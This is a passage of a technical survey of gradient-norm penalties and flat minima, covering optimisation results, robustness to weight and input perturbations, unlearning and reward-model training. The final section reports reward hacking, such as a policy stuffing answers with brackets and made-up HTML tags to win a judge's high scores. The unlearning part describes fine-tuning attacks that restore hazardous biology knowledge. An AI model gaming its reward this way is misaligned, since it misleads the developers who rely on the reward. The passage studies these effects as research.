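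Geiping and colleagues then applied the same settings to other networks. For ResNet50, ResNet152 and DenseNet121, the penalty and the doubled learning rate added about 3.5 to 3.7 points to the clipped runs, and all three ended slightly above SGD. VGG16 gained 1.4 points and ended half a point below SGD.

Without data augmentation, the penalised full-batch ResNet18 reached 89.2 per cent test accuracy. This was almost five points above the 84.3 per cent that SGD reached with its default settings, but doubling SGD's learning rate raised its accuracy to 90.1 per cent and removed that lead.

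### Adding the penalty to well-tuned SGD

Geiping and colleagues also added their penalty to the small-batch SGD baseline. Accuracy went from 95.70 to 95.81 per cent, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They conclude that the penalty makes up for what full-batch training lacks but does not improve training in general.

Zhao and colleagues found larger gains over SGD with their penalty on the unsquared gradient norm. The table gives test errors in per cent. "Cutout" means they also blanked out a random square of each training image.

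| Network | Dataset | Standard training | SAM | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.53 | 2.78 | 2.52 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 18.99 | 16.53 | 16.02 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, cutout | 16.92 | 14.87 | 14.28 |
| VGG16 with batch normalisation | CIFAR-100 | 25.22 | 24.23 | 24.04 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 28.78 | 28.62 | 28.48 |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100, cutout | 26.98 | 27.13 | 27.07 |
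| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 23.64 | 23.16 | 22.87 |
| ResNet101 | ImageNet | 21.97 | 21.02 | 20.53 |

For the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 with basic augmentation, the penalty lowered the error by 3.0 points. SAM, the special case in which the mixing weight α is 1, lowered it by 2.5 points. The other half point came from tuning α, whose best value was usually around 0.8.

Some of that half point may reflect the tuning procedure. Zhao and colleagues first chose the ordinary settings, then tried five lengths ρ for the uphill move, then nine values of α. Their parameter study compares settings by test error, which favours the method with the most settings to try. Results varied between runs by only about 0.2 points, so tuning cannot explain the 3-point gain over standard training. On ImageNet they fixed ρ and tried only two values of α, and the penalty still beat SAM by 0.3 to 0.5 points.

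The penalty gave almost no gain for VGG16 without batch normalisation. Training this network often failed at large learning rates, particularly with SAM. On CIFAR-10 with cutout, SAM could not train at the best learning rate with any value of ρ. At a lower rate its error was 6.17 per cent, compared with 5.31 for standard training and 5.19 for the penalty. On CIFAR-100 with cutout, standard training was best. Zhao and colleagues report only the best runs for this network, sometimes from more than five attempts, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points mean little.

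The two penalties differ in strength late in training, which may explain why only one improved SGD. Geiping and colleagues tied γ to the learning rate, which their SGD schedule lowers to zero, whereas the unsquared penalty gets relatively stronger as the gradient shrinks. Agarwala and Dauphin found that SAM helped more late in training than early, which fits this explanation. However, the experiments also used different networks and different lengths for the uphill move, which was 0.01 for Geiping and colleagues and mostly 0.05 or 0.1 for Zhao and colleagues.

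Karakida and colleagues searched over both γ and the ascent step ε for the squared penalty. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the best settings lay on or near the line γ = ε, which is unnormalised SAM, with ε around 0.1. This is compatible with the preference of Zhao and colleagues for α = 0.8, where α corresponds to the ratio γ/ε, because neighbouring values in Karakida's grid differ by a factor of at least two, which is too coarse to tell a ratio of 0.8 from 1.

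Karakida and colleagues compared ways of computing the penalty, and their tables have no row for training without it. For WideResNet-28-10, however, their grid included γ = 0, so the unpenalised network can have done no better than the worst of the three methods. This gives a lower limit on the gain from the uphill finite difference:

| Dataset | Uphill finite difference | Downhill finite difference | Double backpropagation | Gain over no penalty, at least |
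|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.4 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, augmented | 96.1 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9 | 71.2 | 70.3 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-100, augmented | 81.2 | 80.2 | 80.3 | 1.0 |

The accuracy of 81.2 per cent on augmented CIFAR-100 is an error of 18.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues reached an error of 19.0 per cent with the same architecture and no penalty. Differences between training recipes can therefore be as large as the effect of the penalty, so only comparisons within one recipe are informative.

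### Too strong a penalty

Zhao and colleagues also tried values of α below 0 and above 1. Negative values reward large gradients, and training never converged, even with clipping. Values from 1.1 to 2 made the gradient norm collapse. At α = 2 it fell almost to zero right after training started. At smaller values in this range it stayed stable for a while and then dropped within a few epochs, and test error rose as soon as the norm dropped. The final errors differed between runs, although all the gradient norms were near zero.

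Saddle points of the loss could explain the collapse. SAM can push the weights back towards a saddle when they are within a distance ρ of it. With the update of Zhao and colleagues this distance becomes αρ, so at α = 2 it is twice as large as for SAM. The penalty is also small at a saddle or on a plateau, because the gradient norm is small there even if the network has learned nothing useful.

The squared penalty can also be too strong. In the CIFAR-10 experiment of Smith and colleagues, networks trained with a large penalty coefficient γ could no longer reach high training accuracy, and their test accuracy fell too.

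### Transformers and language models

Zhao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the test accuracy of small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 by 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points over standard training and by 0.2 to 0.7 points over SAM. Even with the penalty or SAM, these networks had errors of 12 to 16 per cent on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.5 per cent for the penalised WideResNet.

The penalty most clearly harms test accuracy when it is combined with learning-rate warmup. In their later paper on adaptive optimisers, Zhao and colleagues tested three schedules that weaken the penalty during warmup. The schedules improved performance on CIFAR-10 by up to 3 per cent over a constant penalty, and larger models depended on them more.

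Dash and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained transformers, the image model ViT-B16 and the language model RoBERTa-base, by training small add-on matrices. They compared natural gradient descent with the penalty, natural gradient descent without it, and AdamW, a widely used version of Adam. On eight language tasks, their double-backpropagation algorithm did better than unpenalised natural gradient descent on seven. In judging whether one sentence follows from another, for example, accuracy rose from 71.0 to 75.2 per cent. The algorithm also beat AdamW on all eight tasks, though by half a point or less on four of them.

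The same algorithm beat unpenalised natural gradient descent on two of five image datasets and lost on three. It scored 88.2 per cent compared with 89.3 on CIFAR-100, and 91.2 compared with 93.1 on a dataset of pet photographs.

The comparison does not isolate the penalty. In Dash and colleagues' update, the penalty is a constant added to the estimated curvature matrices before they are inverted. Their unpenalised baseline also adds a constant, a standard technique called damping, but the value that worked well there was 100 times smaller. Some of the gains may therefore come from stronger damping. On one language task, accuracy made an unusual jump from 85.5 per cent with AdamW to 98.6 per cent with one of the penalised algorithms. Natural gradient descent without the penalty reached 97.2 per cent, so little of that jump can be due to the penalty.

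For language models trained by reinforcement learning, see "Robustness to errors in the reward when training language models".

### Comparison with longer training

An update with the penalty takes at least two gradient computations, so a fair test gives ordinary training about twice as many updates, which most of the comparisons above do not do. Zhao and colleagues trained every ImageNet network for 100 epochs, so their penalised networks used twice as many gradient computations as the standard ones. In the full-batch ablation, every run after the first had 3,000 updates, and the penalised runs again took about twice as much computation.

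Foret and colleagues did account for SAM's extra computation. On CIFAR, they gave ordinary training up to twice as many epochs and used its better result, and SAM still had lower errors. On ImageNet, SAM kept improving as they lengthened training to 400 epochs, while ordinary training began to overfit after 200. Since SAM is the α = 1 case of the unsquared penalty, this is good evidence that most of the gain for convolutional networks remains when both methods use the same amount of computation. Zhao and colleagues improved on SAM with no extra computation per update, but their method requires a search over α.

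The case for the squared penalty is weaker. At the small learning rate, the unpenalised network of Smith and colleagues had already trained for 6,400 epochs and fitted its training data about as well as any of their networks, so longer training was unlikely to close the gap. But they could close it without extra computation by raising the learning rate, whereas the penalty typically made each gradient take 5 to 10 times as much computation. SGD reached the same accuracy as Geiping and colleagues' full-batch recipe with a tenth of the passes through the data, and they do not recommend the recipe for practical use.

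Dash and colleagues' double-backpropagation algorithm took 1,990 seconds in total on CIFAR-100, compared with 10,156 for AdamW and 2,780 for unpenalised natural gradient descent. On one of the language tasks, AdamW was faster, taking 3,011 seconds compared with 4,975 for their algorithm. Each penalised step was faster than an unpenalised natural gradient step, even though it included an extra backward pass. Other differences between the implementations must therefore affect these times, so they do not show how much time the penalty itself adds.

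## Robustness to changes in the weights and in the inputs

Flatness describes how much the loss changes when the weights change, so a flat minimum is robust to small weight changes almost by definition. It is harder to show that a flat minimum is also robust to changes in the inputs, because changing an input does not change the weights.

### Random noise in the weights

Suppose every weight receives an independent random error with mean zero and variance σ². If the errors e are small,

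L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + e·∇L(w) + ½ eᵀHe

Averaged over the noise, the middle term disappears because positive and negative errors are equally likely. In the last term, products of errors in different weights also average to zero, while each squared error averages σ². That leaves the diagonal of the Hessian:

average rise in loss ≈ ½σ² × Hessian trace

In the two-weight model with x = y = 1 and σ = 0.1, the loss rises by 0.021 at the minimum (2, 0.5), where the trace is 4.25, and by 0.010 at (1, 1), where the trace is 2. A penalty that moves training from the first minimum to the second roughly halves this increase.

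Orvieto, Kersting and colleagues (2023), in *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection*, used this formula to design a training method. At each step they add noise to the weights, compute the gradient at the noisy weights, and apply it to the original weights. On average, this minimises the loss plus ½σ² times the trace. In the two-weight model the added term is (σ²/2)(a² + b²)x², whereas the gradient penalty adds γ(a² + b²)x²L. The gradient penalty fades as the network fits its data because it contains the loss L, while the noise keeps pushing the weights towards the flattest minimum. Noise injection is therefore a more direct method than gradient regularisation if the only goal is weight robustness.

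The formula requires small noise, but the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights. Adding noise with σ = 0.1 to each of ResNet18's 11.7 million weights gives a length of about 340. Orvieto and colleagues proved that adding noise to all layers at once can make the variance explode in very wide networks, and that perturbing one layer at a time avoids this.

Barrett and Dherin tested how robust their MNIST networks were to changes in the weights. They multiplied every weight by 1 plus random noise, with noise of up to 300 per cent of the weight's size, and averaged the test accuracy over 100 draws. Networks trained with larger learning rates kept more of their accuracy.

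Noise proportional to the weights raises the loss by ½σ² times the adaptive trace. This trace is the same at every minimum of the two-weight model, so that model predicts no benefit from the penalty in this test. The advantage that Barrett and Dherin measured cannot come from rescaling layers, which makes it more convincing than the same result with equal noise in every weight. But they varied the learning rate, not an explicit penalty, so other effects of large steps could also be responsible. Their large learning rates also gave higher test accuracy, and they cite earlier work by Morcos and colleagues, who found that networks with higher test accuracy tolerate more weight noise.

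### Rounding and pruning

Engineers quantise a network by storing each weight in a few bits. If neighbouring values are a distance Δ apart, the rounding errors are spread between −Δ/2 and Δ/2 and have variance Δ²/12, so the loss rises by about Δ²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. One more bit per weight halves Δ and so divides the rise by four. Reducing the trace to a quarter therefore lowers the rise by as much as adding one bit per weight. In practice Δ usually depends on the range of the weights in a layer or group, so a lower trace helps less when it comes only from scaling some layers up and others down.

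*Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) measures how much rounding to four bits worsened two small language models, nanoGPT and Pythia-70M. On about a million tokens of held-out text, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) rose by 3.4 to 4.5 per cent for nanoGPT and by 10.2 to 14.6 per cent for Pythia-70M, depending on the training method.

Training Pythia-70M with SAM-like perturbations reduced the rise from 10.96 to 10.20 per cent when the optimiser was Muon, which orthogonalises each layer's update. A version that computes only one gradient per update reduced it to 10.55 per cent. With AdamW, SAM reduced the rise from 11.12 to about 10.4 per cent. The perturbations did not help with SGD.

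These gains are small. Perplexity rises of 10.96 and 10.20 per cent correspond to loss rises of 0.104 and 0.097, the second 7 per cent smaller than the first. By the formula above, that reduction is equivalent to about a twentieth of a bit per weight. The choice of optimiser made a larger difference than the perturbations.

Pruning a weight wᵢ sets it to zero, which changes it by its own size, so near a minimum the loss rises by about ½wᵢ²Hᵢᵢ, where Hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight. Summed over all weights, these terms equal half the adaptive trace. In the two-weight model, removing either weight raises the loss by 0.5 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1). A penalty that only balances the layers therefore doesn't make a network easier to prune.

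### Further training and unlearning

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, but in a chosen direction. This matters for unlearning, where developers train a language model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make biological weapons. In *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) removed hazardous biology knowledge from the model Zephyr-7B-beta, then fine-tuned it for one epoch on 20, 40 or 60 of the forgotten examples. The model could again give harmful answers like the original's.

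The training loss for unlearning has two parts. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted material, and the retain loss protects its other abilities. Applying SAM to the forget loss alone is meant to make the forgetting last, and to first order it adds the penalty ρ‖∇ℓ_f‖.

Here the gradient norm matters directly, and the argument doesn't depend on flatness. An attacker who takes one gradient step of size η to undo the forgetting raises the forget loss by about η‖∇ℓ_f‖², so the squared gradient norm is the initial speed of relearning. At a minimum of a single loss the penalty is zero, but training on the two losses together stops where their gradients cancel, and the gradient of the forget loss, and so the penalty, can still be large there.

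Fan and colleagues report that SAM and other smoothing methods consistently made unlearned models harder to retrain, both on hazardous knowledge and on a benchmark about copyrighted text. The alternatives to SAM they discuss include a direct gradient penalty and averaging the weights over training. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) uses SAM for the same purpose when unlearning hallucination in models that handle both images and text.

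However, an attacker can move the weights further than SAM's radius ρ. Adam's first step changes almost every weight by about the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.00001, that step alone moves a model of 7 billion weights a distance of about 0.8, compared with the radius of 0.05 that Foret and colleagues recommend. SAM can slow relearning, but it does not rule out relearning by a more persistent attacker.

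### Weight gradients and input gradients

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network fail. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) describes an ImageNet classifier whose accuracy falls from 84 per cent to zero under changes that people can't see.

The gradient that matters here is ∇ₓℓ, the vector of derivatives of one example's loss with respect to its inputs. Drucker and Le Cun penalised the squared length of this vector in 1992. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derive their penalty from an imaginary attacker who changes an input x by v and pays a cost of ‖v‖²/(2δ). If the loss is nearly linear around x, the attacker's best choice is v = δ∇ₓℓ, and the loss minus the cost is then

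ℓ(x) + (δ/2)‖∇ₓℓ‖²

Training against an attacker who changes the inputs is the same as training with the input-gradient penalty. The same derivation applied to the weights gives L + (γ/2)‖∇L‖², so gradient regularisation defends against an attacker who changes the weights.

The attacker who perturbs the weights makes a single change that affects every example in the batch, whereas the attacker who perturbs the inputs can change each example differently.

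### How the first layer connects them

For one example at a time, a change to the input is equivalent to a change to the weights. A fully connected network first multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₁. If the input changes by d, the result is

W₁(x + d) = (W₁ + E)x, with E = W₁dxᵀ/‖x‖²

because xᵀx = ‖x‖². Everything after the first layer responds exactly as if the input had stayed the same and the weights had changed by E. The length of E is at most ‖W₁‖‖d‖/‖x‖, where ‖W₁‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

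The gradients are connected in the same way. Let g be the gradient of the example's loss with respect to W₁x. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the first-layer weights is gxᵀ, which has length ‖g‖‖x‖. The gradient with respect to the input is W₁ᵀg, which has length at most ‖W₁‖‖g‖. Therefore

‖∇ₓℓ‖ ≤ (‖W₁‖/‖x‖) × ‖gradient of ℓ with respect to W₁‖

The first layer of a convolutional network applies the same weights at many positions, so contributions from different positions can cancel in the weight gradient. Suppose one nonzero shared weight multiplies two pixels, each equal to 1, and the loss has slope +1 in the first product and −1 in the second. The gradient is then zero for the weight but nonzero for each pixel, so the inequality fails for the weights that training adjusts.

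Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, built a theory on this connection. They consider networks with a single output f that fit their training data exactly under squared loss. As in the task of Wen and colleagues, the Hessian trace is then the average squared length of the gradient of f with respect to the weights. Since the first layer holds only some of the weights,

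(1/N) Σ ‖∇ₓf(xᵢ)‖² ≤ (‖W₁‖² / smallest ‖xᵢ‖²) × Hessian trace

A low trace therefore makes the output change slowly around the training examples, provided that the first layer's weights are not too large.

In the two-weight model with x = y = 1, the left-hand side is 1 at every minimum, because every minimum computes the same function. The right-hand side is 2 at (1, 1), about 10,000 at (10, 0.1) and almost exactly 1 at (0.1, 10). Of these three, the bound is tightest at (0.1, 10), which is about fifty times as sharp as the flattest minimum, (1, 1), so the bound depends on the size of the first layer as well as the trace.

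Ma and Ying argue that training rarely produces such unbalanced layers, for the same reason that gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant. In a fully connected network trained on Fashion-MNIST, the average norm of the first-layer matrix rose from 1.03 to 2.27 over 50,000 steps and had almost stopped growing by then. That growth loosens the bound nearly fivefold.

### Ma and Ying's robustness theorem

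Their theorem on adversarial robustness replaces the trace with a condition on SGD. A minimum is stable of order k if the k-th moments of small deviations from it stay bounded under SGD. Suppose this holds for learning rate η and batch size B, and the gradient of f with respect to the weights grows by at most about a factor C nearby. Then for every input x within a sufficiently small distance δ of a training example xᵢ,

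|f(x) − f(xᵢ)| ≤ C√D · R · [(2Nn/B)^(1/2k) · √(2B/η) + 1] · δ

Here D is the number of inputs per example, n is the number of weights, and R is the norm of the transposed first-layer matrix divided by the smallest norm among the training examples. Both norms use 2k-th powers instead of squares.

The bound shrinks with a larger learning rate and, for large k, with smaller batches. These settings also lead SGD to flatter minima. However, the bound is too large to guarantee much. For 50,000 examples, 11.7 million weights and a learning rate of 0.1, the first term in the bracket is about 4.8 million when k = 1. When k is very large, this term falls to √(2B/η), which is 20 for batches of 20. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 inputs, and with C = R = 1, the theorem then allows a change of length 0.01 in the image to move the output by about 12.

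Ma and Ying also measured the weight gradients and input gradients of a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and a VGG-11 on CIFAR-10. Across networks trained with different learning rates and batch sizes, the sizes of the two gradients were strongly correlated, and both were smaller after training with large learning rates and small batches. This supports the connection through the first layer, even in a convolutional network. But Ma and Ying did not measure the success of attacks, and the learning rate can affect each gradient separately.

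### Why a small average gradient is not enough

The penalty on the full training loss acts on the average of the single-example gradients. Large gradients can cancel in that average, as they do in Opazo's dataset of three examples. *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that fails on this dataset. The formula relies on curvature and omits each example's slope.

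Opazo also tested the omitted slope term in five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using 2,048 test images. For each image, Opazo moved the output of the last hidden layer in the direction that raises the loss fastest. For moves of 0.1 per cent of that output's length, the slope term was typically 10.6 times as large as the curvature term. For moves of up to 0.3 per cent, the loss rose by more than the curvature term for every image.

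Opazo's corrected bound keeps the slope. If h is the output of the last hidden layer, d is the move and M is the largest distance between the weight vectors of any two classes, then

ℓ(h + d) − ℓ(h) ≤ ‖d‖ ‖∇ₕℓ‖ + (M²/8)‖d‖²

The bound on the rise in loss does not require training to have reached a minimum. It held in all 71,680 measurements. For the smallest moves it was typically within 4 per cent of the true rise, but for moves of 1 per cent it was about 38 times too high. Turning the bound into a guarantee for images also requires a limit on how much the earlier layers can amplify a change.

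Gradient regularisation with small batches also penalises the individual gradients to some extent, through the disagreement term. That term shrinks roughly as 1/B, so this effect is about 128 times weaker with batches of 128 than with batches of one. Even penalising each example's gradient separately can leave the output changing steeply with the input, because with squared loss these gradients are all zero once the network fits its data exactly.

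### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

Walter and colleagues also found that attacking image classifiers often moved the images from sharp regions of the loss into much flatter ones, where the network misclassified them with high confidence. This finding does not depend on their formula. They call these regions the "Uncanny Valley". Low curvature at an input therefore doesn't show that the prediction there is correct. They conclude that flatness gives robustness close to the examples where it is measured, but not farther away.

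Confidence can also make the input gradient small without making a network more robust. In the same two-class classifier with a single weight w, an example with x = 1 should have a positive score wx. With w = 3, the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss has length 0.14. With w = 12, its length is about 0.00007, almost 2,000 times smaller. In both cases the attacker has to move x by 1 to reverse the answer.

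Finlay and Oberman avoid this problem in their theory by using the difference between the highest wrong score and the correct score as the loss. Multiplying all the scores by four then multiplies both the margin and the slope by four. A small slope and a large margin at the image still don't guarantee robustness, because the slope must stay small throughout the distance the attacker can cover. In a ReLU network, it can increase abruptly a short distance from the image.

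### Flatness in adversarially trained networks

The standard defence is adversarial training, which attacks each training image and teaches the network to classify the altered version. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) compared many variants of it on CIFAR-10, mostly using their own ResNet18 networks. They measured flatness by how much the loss on attacked images, called the robust loss, rises when the weights change.

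Across these networks, the average rise in robust loss under random weight changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust loss itself. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the networks, was 0.87. The correlation for the worst-case rise was only 0.54. Both the average and worst-case measures scale the weight changes to the size of each layer. The unscaled largest Hessian eigenvalue was not correlated with robustness, and rescaling one network changed that eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505 or 7,936 without affecting the network's robustness.

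This correlation is much stronger than those between sharpness and ordinary test error in modern networks. However, adversarial training is prone to robust overfitting, in which robustness on new images begins to decline while robustness on the training images keeps improving. Flatness declines at the same time. Stopping training early, at the best moment, avoids most of the damage, and Stutz and colleagues report robust errors with and without early stopping. The table shows some of their results, with flatness measured at the end of training.

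| Addition to adversarial training | Average rise in robust loss (lower = flatter) | Robust error, full training (%) | Robust error, early stopping (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.21 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 0.35 | 54.3 | 53.6 |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 58.6 | 56.9 |
| Weight averaging | 1.28 | 60.0 | 53.0 |
| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 48.9 | 48.9 |

Adversarial weight perturbation, which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2020, is close to SAM applied to attacked images. Before each update it moves the weights in the direction that raises the robust loss, so the network is trained against changes to both its weights and its inputs. It lowered the robust error by 8.5 percentage points after full training, but only by 1.0 point with early stopping. Entropy-SGD, an optimiser that favours flat regions, produced the flattest network in the table, yet with early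 stopping it did worse than plain adversarial training.

Most of the benefit of flatness in these experiments therefore seems to come from preventing robust overfitting. Making the weights flatter adds little in them once training stops at the right time. Flatness may still matter, though, because early stopping itself leads to flatter weights, as Stutz and colleagues point out.

All of these networks were trained on attacked images, so the results don't show what a penalty on weight gradients achieves by itself. Stutz and colleagues do not expect flatness of the ordinary loss to correlate with adversarial robustness, but Walter and colleagues cite two earlier studies, one by Wei and colleagues in 2023, as evidence that sharpness-aware training improves robustness without adversarial examples. Fan and colleagues report a similar side effect in language models, where smoothing the forget loss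 also helped against jailbreaks, prompts written to recover the forgotten knowledge without changing the weights.

### Penalising the input gradient directly

Penalties on the input gradient act on each example separately, so gradients from different examples cannot cancel. For years these penalties were less effective than adversarial training. Finlay and Oberman made them practical for ImageNet by replacing double backpropagation with a finite difference, so that training took only about 50 per cent longer than ordinary training. They report robustness competitive with standard adversarial training.

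Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues came close to the robustness of the best adversarial training of the time with a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer. They penalised the sum of the absolute values of the loss's derivatives with respect to the input. To first order, an attacker who can change each input value by at most ε can raise the loss by at most ε times this sum. They started from a pretrained network and trained only on unaltered images. The table gives the accuracy in per cent under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, for three limits on the change per pixel.

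| Training | Unaltered images | Limit 1/255 | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial training | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

At the largest limit, the penalty reached 92 per cent of adversarial training's robust accuracy with 63 per cent of the computation. Like adversarial training, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by about 6 or 7 points.

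They attribute the success to smooth activation functions, which vision transformers use but many older networks do not. A ReLU's slope jumps where its input crosses zero, so the gradient at an image is a poor guide to the gradient just beyond the nearest jump. A smooth activation's slope changes gradually, so lowering the gradient at the image also lowers it nearby.

These results support Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on input gradients, not the penalty on weight gradients. In a related comparison, an ordinary Swin transformer had an average input-gradient norm of 3,892, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one. To have a similar effect, a weight-gradient penalty would have to reduce input gradients about a hundredfold through an indirect connection that weakens with cancellation.

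### Corrupted images and other changes of data

Blur, noise and compression alter images without being designed to fool the network. Mason-Williams and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, averaging accuracy over all corruption types at five levels of severity. Networks trained with weight decay, data augmentation or SAM often reached sharper minima and were more accurate on corrupted images than networks trained without them.

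The measure is accuracy on corrupted images rather than the drop caused by corruption, so a network that does better on clean images starts with an advantage. Higher accuracy on corrupted images may therefore reflect better generalisation overall, but in these comparisons it did not require a flatter minimum.

Evidence on whether flatter minima help with data from other sources is also mixed. According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, a 2021 method by Cha and colleagues, which averages weights from closely spaced training steps to find flatter minima, improves performance on new kinds of images. But among the CLIP models that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied, the sharper ones did better on unfamiliar images. Flatness on the training data is a poor guide in such cases, because the loss on the new data can have a different shape.

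## Robustness to errors in the reward when training language models

The loss can also have the wrong shape because the training signal is wrong. This is especially dangerous in reinforcement learning, because training pushes the model towards outputs with high rewards, including rewards assigned by mistake.

### Proxy rewards and the KL penalty

In this setting researchers call the language model a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Ackermann and colleagues train with a variant of GRPO, a method that samples several answers to each prompt (eight here) and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. Training aims to increase J, the average reward.

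The reward is a proxy for what the developers want, and Ackermann and colleagues test three kinds of reward. The first is a reward model, trained on pairs of answers in which a person or another model has marked the better one. It assigns each answer a score R, and the Bradley–Terry model turns two scores into the probability that the first answer is better, σ(R₁ − R₂), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The Bradley–Terry loss is the average of −ln of the probability given to the preferred answer, so a low loss means an accurate reward model. The second kind is a rule-based reward, which compares the final answer with a known solution and checks its format. The third is a language-model judge, which reads the answer and grades it.

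*Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as a breakdown in the correlation between a proxy reward and the true reward. The two correlate on a reference policy's answers, but stop correlating once training optimises the proxy. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' runs, the policy learned to fill its answers with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags, and these answers received high scores from the judge.

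The usual safeguard subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and its starting point from the expected reward. At the optimum, each answer's starting probability is multiplied by exp(R/β), where R is its reward, and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the policy starts with a probability of 10 per cent for the right answer, 1 per cent for a wrong answer that fools the proxy, and 89 per cent for everything else. If the right answer and the wrong answer that fools the proxy each earn a reward of 1, everything else earns 0 and β is 0.2, the probabilities become 86, 8.6 and 5 per cent. The wrong answer that fools the proxy is still a tenth as likely as the right one. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, describe this as a filter, which changes how often the policy gives rewarded answers but not the mix among equally rewarded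 ones.

*Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (2021) gives a theoretical reason to regularise a policy by showing that the regularised policy is exactly the one that maximises a worst-case version of the reward. But regularising with a KL penalty slows training and limits how far the policy can improve. GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without the penalty, while Kimi K2 was trained with it.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate proxy

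Ackermann and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a penalty on ‖∇J‖². They argue that this leads training to flat maxima of the proxy reward, that flatness in the weights implies flatness in the answers, and that a proxy reward that is steep in the answers must be wrong. Earlier sections examined the first step, and two propositions cover the other two.

The first proposition treats an answer as a vector of numbers. The policy computes a mean answer from the prompt and adds Gaussian noise of fixed spread. Small changes to the weights must be able to move the mean in any direction, and the proxy must be smooth, meaning that its slope changes by at most c per unit of distance. Suppose that no weight change up to a given size lowers the average reward by more than h. Since each small shift of the answer corresponds to some weight change, no shift up to some distance D lowers it by more than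 h either. The slope of the proxy at the mean answer is then at most

G = h/D + cD/2 + c × (average length of the noise)

If two answers are closer than δ but their rewards differ by more than K, at least one of them is farther than (K/δ − G)/c from the mean. The probability of such a pair is therefore at most twice the probability that noise moves a single answer that far from the mean.

If answers are one-dimensional, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, c = 5, D = 0.2 and h = 0.1, then G is about 1.4. In that case, the probability of a pair that lies within a distance of 0.1 and has a reward gap of more than 0.3 is at most 0.3 per cent. If h is 0.3 instead, the bound is 46 per cent.

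The second proposition assumes that the true reward is Lipschitz continuous, changing by at most L per unit of distance. Two answers within δ then differ in true reward by at most Lδ. If the proxy puts a gap larger than K between them, and K exceeds Lδ, the proxy must be wrong. The Bradley–Terry loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

2(σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² × (probability of such a pair)

If Lδ is 0.2 and K is 2, the better answer should get at most 55 per cent of the preferences, but the proxy assigns at least 88 per cent to one of the two. Every such pair adds at least 0.22 to the loss.

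The first proposition comes largely from *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Yoon, 2025), which required the reward to be exactly constant around the maximum. Both versions of the proposition give an upper bound on D: the size of the weight change times the largest factor by which the mean answer responds to it. A guarantee needs a lower bound, which would use the smallest factor.

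The proof also depends less on flatness than it seems to. At an exact maximum for a single prompt, the average reward has zero slope, so smoothness alone limits the drop over a distance D to cD²/2. In the example this is 0.1, so the case h = 0.3 cannot occur there. The flatness condition strengthens the result only before training reaches a maximum, or when the slopes for different prompts cancel. Even before the maximum, a small ‖∇J‖ directly limits the slope in the answers without the flatness condition, again with the smallest response factor.

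The two propositions cover only errors that come from steepness. A proxy with no steep pairs can still be wrong everywhere, but the second proposition then gives a lower bound of only zero on the excess loss.

The assumptions hold poorly for text. Words are discrete, so the policy is not Gaussian and a small shift of an answer has no obvious meaning. The smoothness and Lipschitz conditions also require a distance between answers. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring it with the language model's hidden states, so that answers with similar meanings are close together. They concede that in mathematics the true reward may not be continuous in any such distance, since changing one digit can make a right answer wrong. The propositions therefore motivate the experiments without explaining their results.

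### Reference resets

The first experiments used reference resets rather than an explicit gradient-norm penalty. This technique, from 2025, keeps the KL penalty but moves its reference point to the current policy at intervals, here usually every 200 steps. The task was to summarise Reddit posts. A larger "gold" reward model stood in for human preferences, so the experimenters could measure the true reward exactly.

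In a run with Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion weights, the gradient norm jumped after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient norm fell, along with the sharpness (measured as the largest drop in reward over 32 random changes to the weights) and the Bradley–Terry loss on the policy's own summaries.

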